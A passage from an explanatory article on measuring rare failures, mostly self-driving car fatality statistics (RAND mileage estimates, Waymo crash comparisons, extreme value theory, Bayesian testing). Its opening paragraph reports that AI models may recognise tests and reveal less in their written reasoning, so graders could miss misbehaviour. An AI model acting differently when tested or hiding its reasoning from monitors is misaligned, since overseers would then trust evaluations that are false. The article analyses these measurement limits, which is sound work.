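A close match across all conversations could still hide a difference in the few where severe failures occur. The first measure shows only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the second misses any suspicion the model does not write down. The graders also rely on written reasoning to detect misaligned conduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If newer models reveal less in their reasoning, the graders could record a fall in misbehaviour that has not happened, both in the replay and after release.

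## Self-driving cars and the rate of fatal crashes

Evaluators usually compare self-driving cars with human drivers, whose crashes and mileage governments have recorded for decades. Deaths are the most serious failure and are very rare, with 1.09 per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

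### The miles a road test needs

The easiest case is a fleet that causes no deaths at all. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but by then the cars would already be in widespread use.

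A fleet that has some fatal crashes needs far more miles. If h is the human rate and the fleet's true rate is lower by a fraction A, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement takes about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A)/(A²h)

miles. These are Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of failure:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
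| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" also estimates that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate, but a test of that length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements require far more miles. For an 80% chance of detection, a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, while halving the death rate would take about 1.1 billion by the same formula. The 1.1 billion figure is rough because the formula assumes more deaths than the six or so expected over that distance.

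Waymo's robotaxis have the longest published driverless record in the United States. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but that minimum assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts in this comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. With one death, the minimum rises to about 435 million miles. At Waymo's published pace of just over 4 million miles a week, reaching 11 billion miles would take about 50 years.

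### Waymo and human drivers by severity

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare now. The table combines Waymo's latest figures with *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The rows for 50 million miles come from this study and cover 2021 to 2024.

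| Outcome | Miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash worth reporting to police | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Nonfatal injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Any injury | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 271 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
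| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death | 50 million | 0 | 0.02 | – | – |

Waymo's text gives percentages without intervals, so the intervals in the rows for 271 million miles are calculated from the crash counts those percentages imply, treating the human rate as exact. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and three serious crashes, compared with about 58. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference in serious crashes, even with a count as low as three. Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the count of serious crashes could still rise. If it were six instead of three, the reduction would be 90%.

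Single cities have much less data. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no better than humans would have none about 15% of the time. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that comparison involved just two Waymo crashes. Over the 21 million miles Waymo has now driven there, its injury crash rate is 84% below the human rate.

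The human benchmark is also an estimate. Waymo uses police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful person in a new car. Waymo cites an insurance study that comes closer to that comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

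Soon after the RAND study appeared, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, mailing-list reply, 2016). This needs only a million or so miles, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's. Waymo's advantage is larger for serious crashes than for milder ones. In its figures, about 6% of human drivers' injury crashes are serious, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. Predicting Waymo's serious crashes from its injury crashes at the human rate would therefore have given about ten instead of three. This error makes Waymo look worse than it is, but the same method would make a system that crashed rarely and at high speed look better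 than it is.

### Too few deaths to rank

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal Waymo crashes is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

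This human rate is about twice the national one that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts vehicles involved instead of deaths. A collision that kills one person but involves two cars counts twice. This unit is fairer for a driverless fleet because Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver is also involved. In Waymo's example, all police-reported crashes in 2022 came to 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

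At 2.2 per 100 million, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but its category for serious injury or death contains only three. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the three were fatal:

| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

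A count of one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than human drivers', but a count of two would fall just short of the usual 5% standard. A single crash, possibly one in which a Waymo was standing still, can therefore determine whether the result is statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. The calculation is also approximate, because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

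These figures combine miles from many versions of Waymo's software and vehicles as if they were one system. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million miles through March, so roughly 51 million of the total come from the following three months. If the current software had driven all of those without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Older miles are still informative if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the mileage cannot confirm that assumption.

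Ranking driverless companies against one another is harder still. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes and 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were possibly worth reporting to police, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the government doesn't require companies to publish their mileage and the others release little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators, which doesn't require mileage but doesn't produce rates. Treating a crash type's share as its rate can be misleading. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of the human benchmark's, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the human benchmark. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for other types are lower still, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

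### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so traffic researchers have used extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes happen from data on near misses. They need a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision. A popular one is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

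The method has four steps:

1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Reverse its sign, so that 2 seconds becomes −2 and more dangerous encounters have higher values. A crash is then any value of zero or more.
3. Choose a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances.
4. Extend the curve to zero and read off the chance of passing it.

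If a share ζ of encounters exceed the threshold, the estimated chance of a crash in one encounter is

ζ[1 + ξ(0 − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The estimate doesn't require any crashes in the data, but it depends heavily on the tail index ξ. Suppose sensors record 100,000 encounters, 1,000 of which come within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and the fitted scale σ is 0.3 seconds.

| Tail index ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per 100,000 encounters |
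|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

With an index of −0.2, the fitted tail ends at zero, so the model implies that the cars can never crash. With an estimate of −0.1 from 1,000 near misses, the 95% interval for the index runs from about −0.16 to −0.04. Even if the scale were known exactly, the forecast could range from 0.06 to 3.5 crashes. An evaluator could not use forecasts this uncertain to rank two fleets unless one was many times safer than the other.

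In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) estimated the frequency of right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Their estimates had a promising relationship with crash records, but their simulations suggested that a reasonably reliable estimate would take three to six weeks of observation.

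Agreement of this kind is a fairly weak test because the crash records are uncertain too. For an intersection with four recorded crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number is 1.1 to 10.2, so two estimates could differ ninefold and both fit the record. The test also covered only one type of crash between human drivers. It did not show that near misses can predict deaths, which would also require an estimate of how often crashes are fatal.

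In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) concluded that the method could reduce the amount of driving needed to validate automated vehicles, but that the choice of measure significantly changes the result. Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. For example, a car two metres behind another on a motorway at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it would hit the car ahead almost immediately if that car braked.

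### Crashes that leave no near misses

Extending the curve to zero assumes that crashes are the far end of the same range as near misses. This is reasonable when the usual cause is late braking, because braking slightly late causes a near miss and braking even later, which happens far less often, causes a crash.

A pedestrian whom the car never detects is different, because the car doesn't brake. Suppose the car's path is 2 metres wide and the pedestrian crosses it at 1.4 metres per second, which takes about 1.4 seconds. The car hits the pedestrian if it arrives during those 1.4 seconds, and misses by less than a second if it arrives in the second before or after. If the timing is random, there are about seven crashes for every ten near misses, compared with one per thousand in the example with an index of −0.1. Adding ten such near misses to the existing 1,000 would hardly change the fitted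 curve, but the fault would cause about seven crashes where the curve predicts one.

The ten near misses would probably be absent from the data as well. A car calculates time to collision from the objects it detects, so it has no record of passing close to someone it did not detect. Roadside cameras or a second set of sensors could help, provided they don't miss the same objects.

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, so sensor coverage alone would not have prevented the crash. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her and, as Teoh and colleagues note, probably injured her further. Time to collision, which is used to measure near misses, covers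 only the period before impact, so no amount of near-miss data could have shown how the car would behave afterwards.

### Testing combined with other evidence

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion about testing aircraft software decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates that life-critical systems require. A common target for aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of testing with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

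Engineers had hoped to avoid this by building several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together about once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing that the failures are independent would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

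Driving is a less demanding case than flight because human drivers, at an average of 25 miles per hour, have about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aircraft target. A large fleet can therefore collect useful evidence about deaths within a few years, while an aircraft maker cannot test its software to the required standard before the first flight.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what a failure-free record implies about future reliability. If an evaluator starts with no useful information about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is about t/(t + s). When s equals t, the chance is 50%, so a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash would have an even chance of driving the next 100 million without one. Littlewood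 and Strigini accepted that proofs, design reviews and experience with similar systems can add confidence, but they doubted that all of this evidence combined could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

Later work tries to calculate how much such evidence is worth. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The evaluator states only a prior confidence θ that the death rate is at or below some very low level ε. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. For a test without deaths, the worst case is a rate of exactly ε with probability θ and a rate just above the human rate h otherwise. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

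θe^(−εn)/[θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn)].

If ε is a hundredth of Kalra and Paddock's human rate, reaching 95% confidence takes the following distances:

| Prior confidence in the very low rate | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An evaluator who starts with 50% confidence in the lower rate needs almost exactly the number of miles RAND calculated. Starting at 90% cuts that number by three-quarters, and starting below 50% raises it. A single death would erase the saving. With these two candidate rates, it divides the odds of the lower one by 100, and restoring them takes another 427 million miles without a death.

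The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the road test, and simulation is the most obvious source. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other one. This is direct evidence about deaths, which the road data can't yet provide. But the simulation covers only crashes that humans have had, so it can't reveal failures unique to automated cars, such as dragging a pedestrian after a collision.

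Simulations can also underestimate risk because simulated traffic and sensors differ from real ones. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers prove that the expected failure rate is below a stated limit, rather than that the car is safe in every possible situation. This goal is more realistic, but the proof needs a sound estimate of how often dangerous situations arise, which is hardest to obtain for the rarest ones.

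Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and recommended pilot programmes with rules that change as evidence accumulates. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how quickly a pilot could grow. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death and its rate is within the 95% limit, another n miles would cause at most about three deaths on average. Doubling the total mileage at each stage keeps that maximum at about three per stage, as long as the software and driving conditions stay the same and no deaths occur. The count would have to restart if the fleet moved to motorways or snowy cities, because the earlier miles were driven in different conditions.
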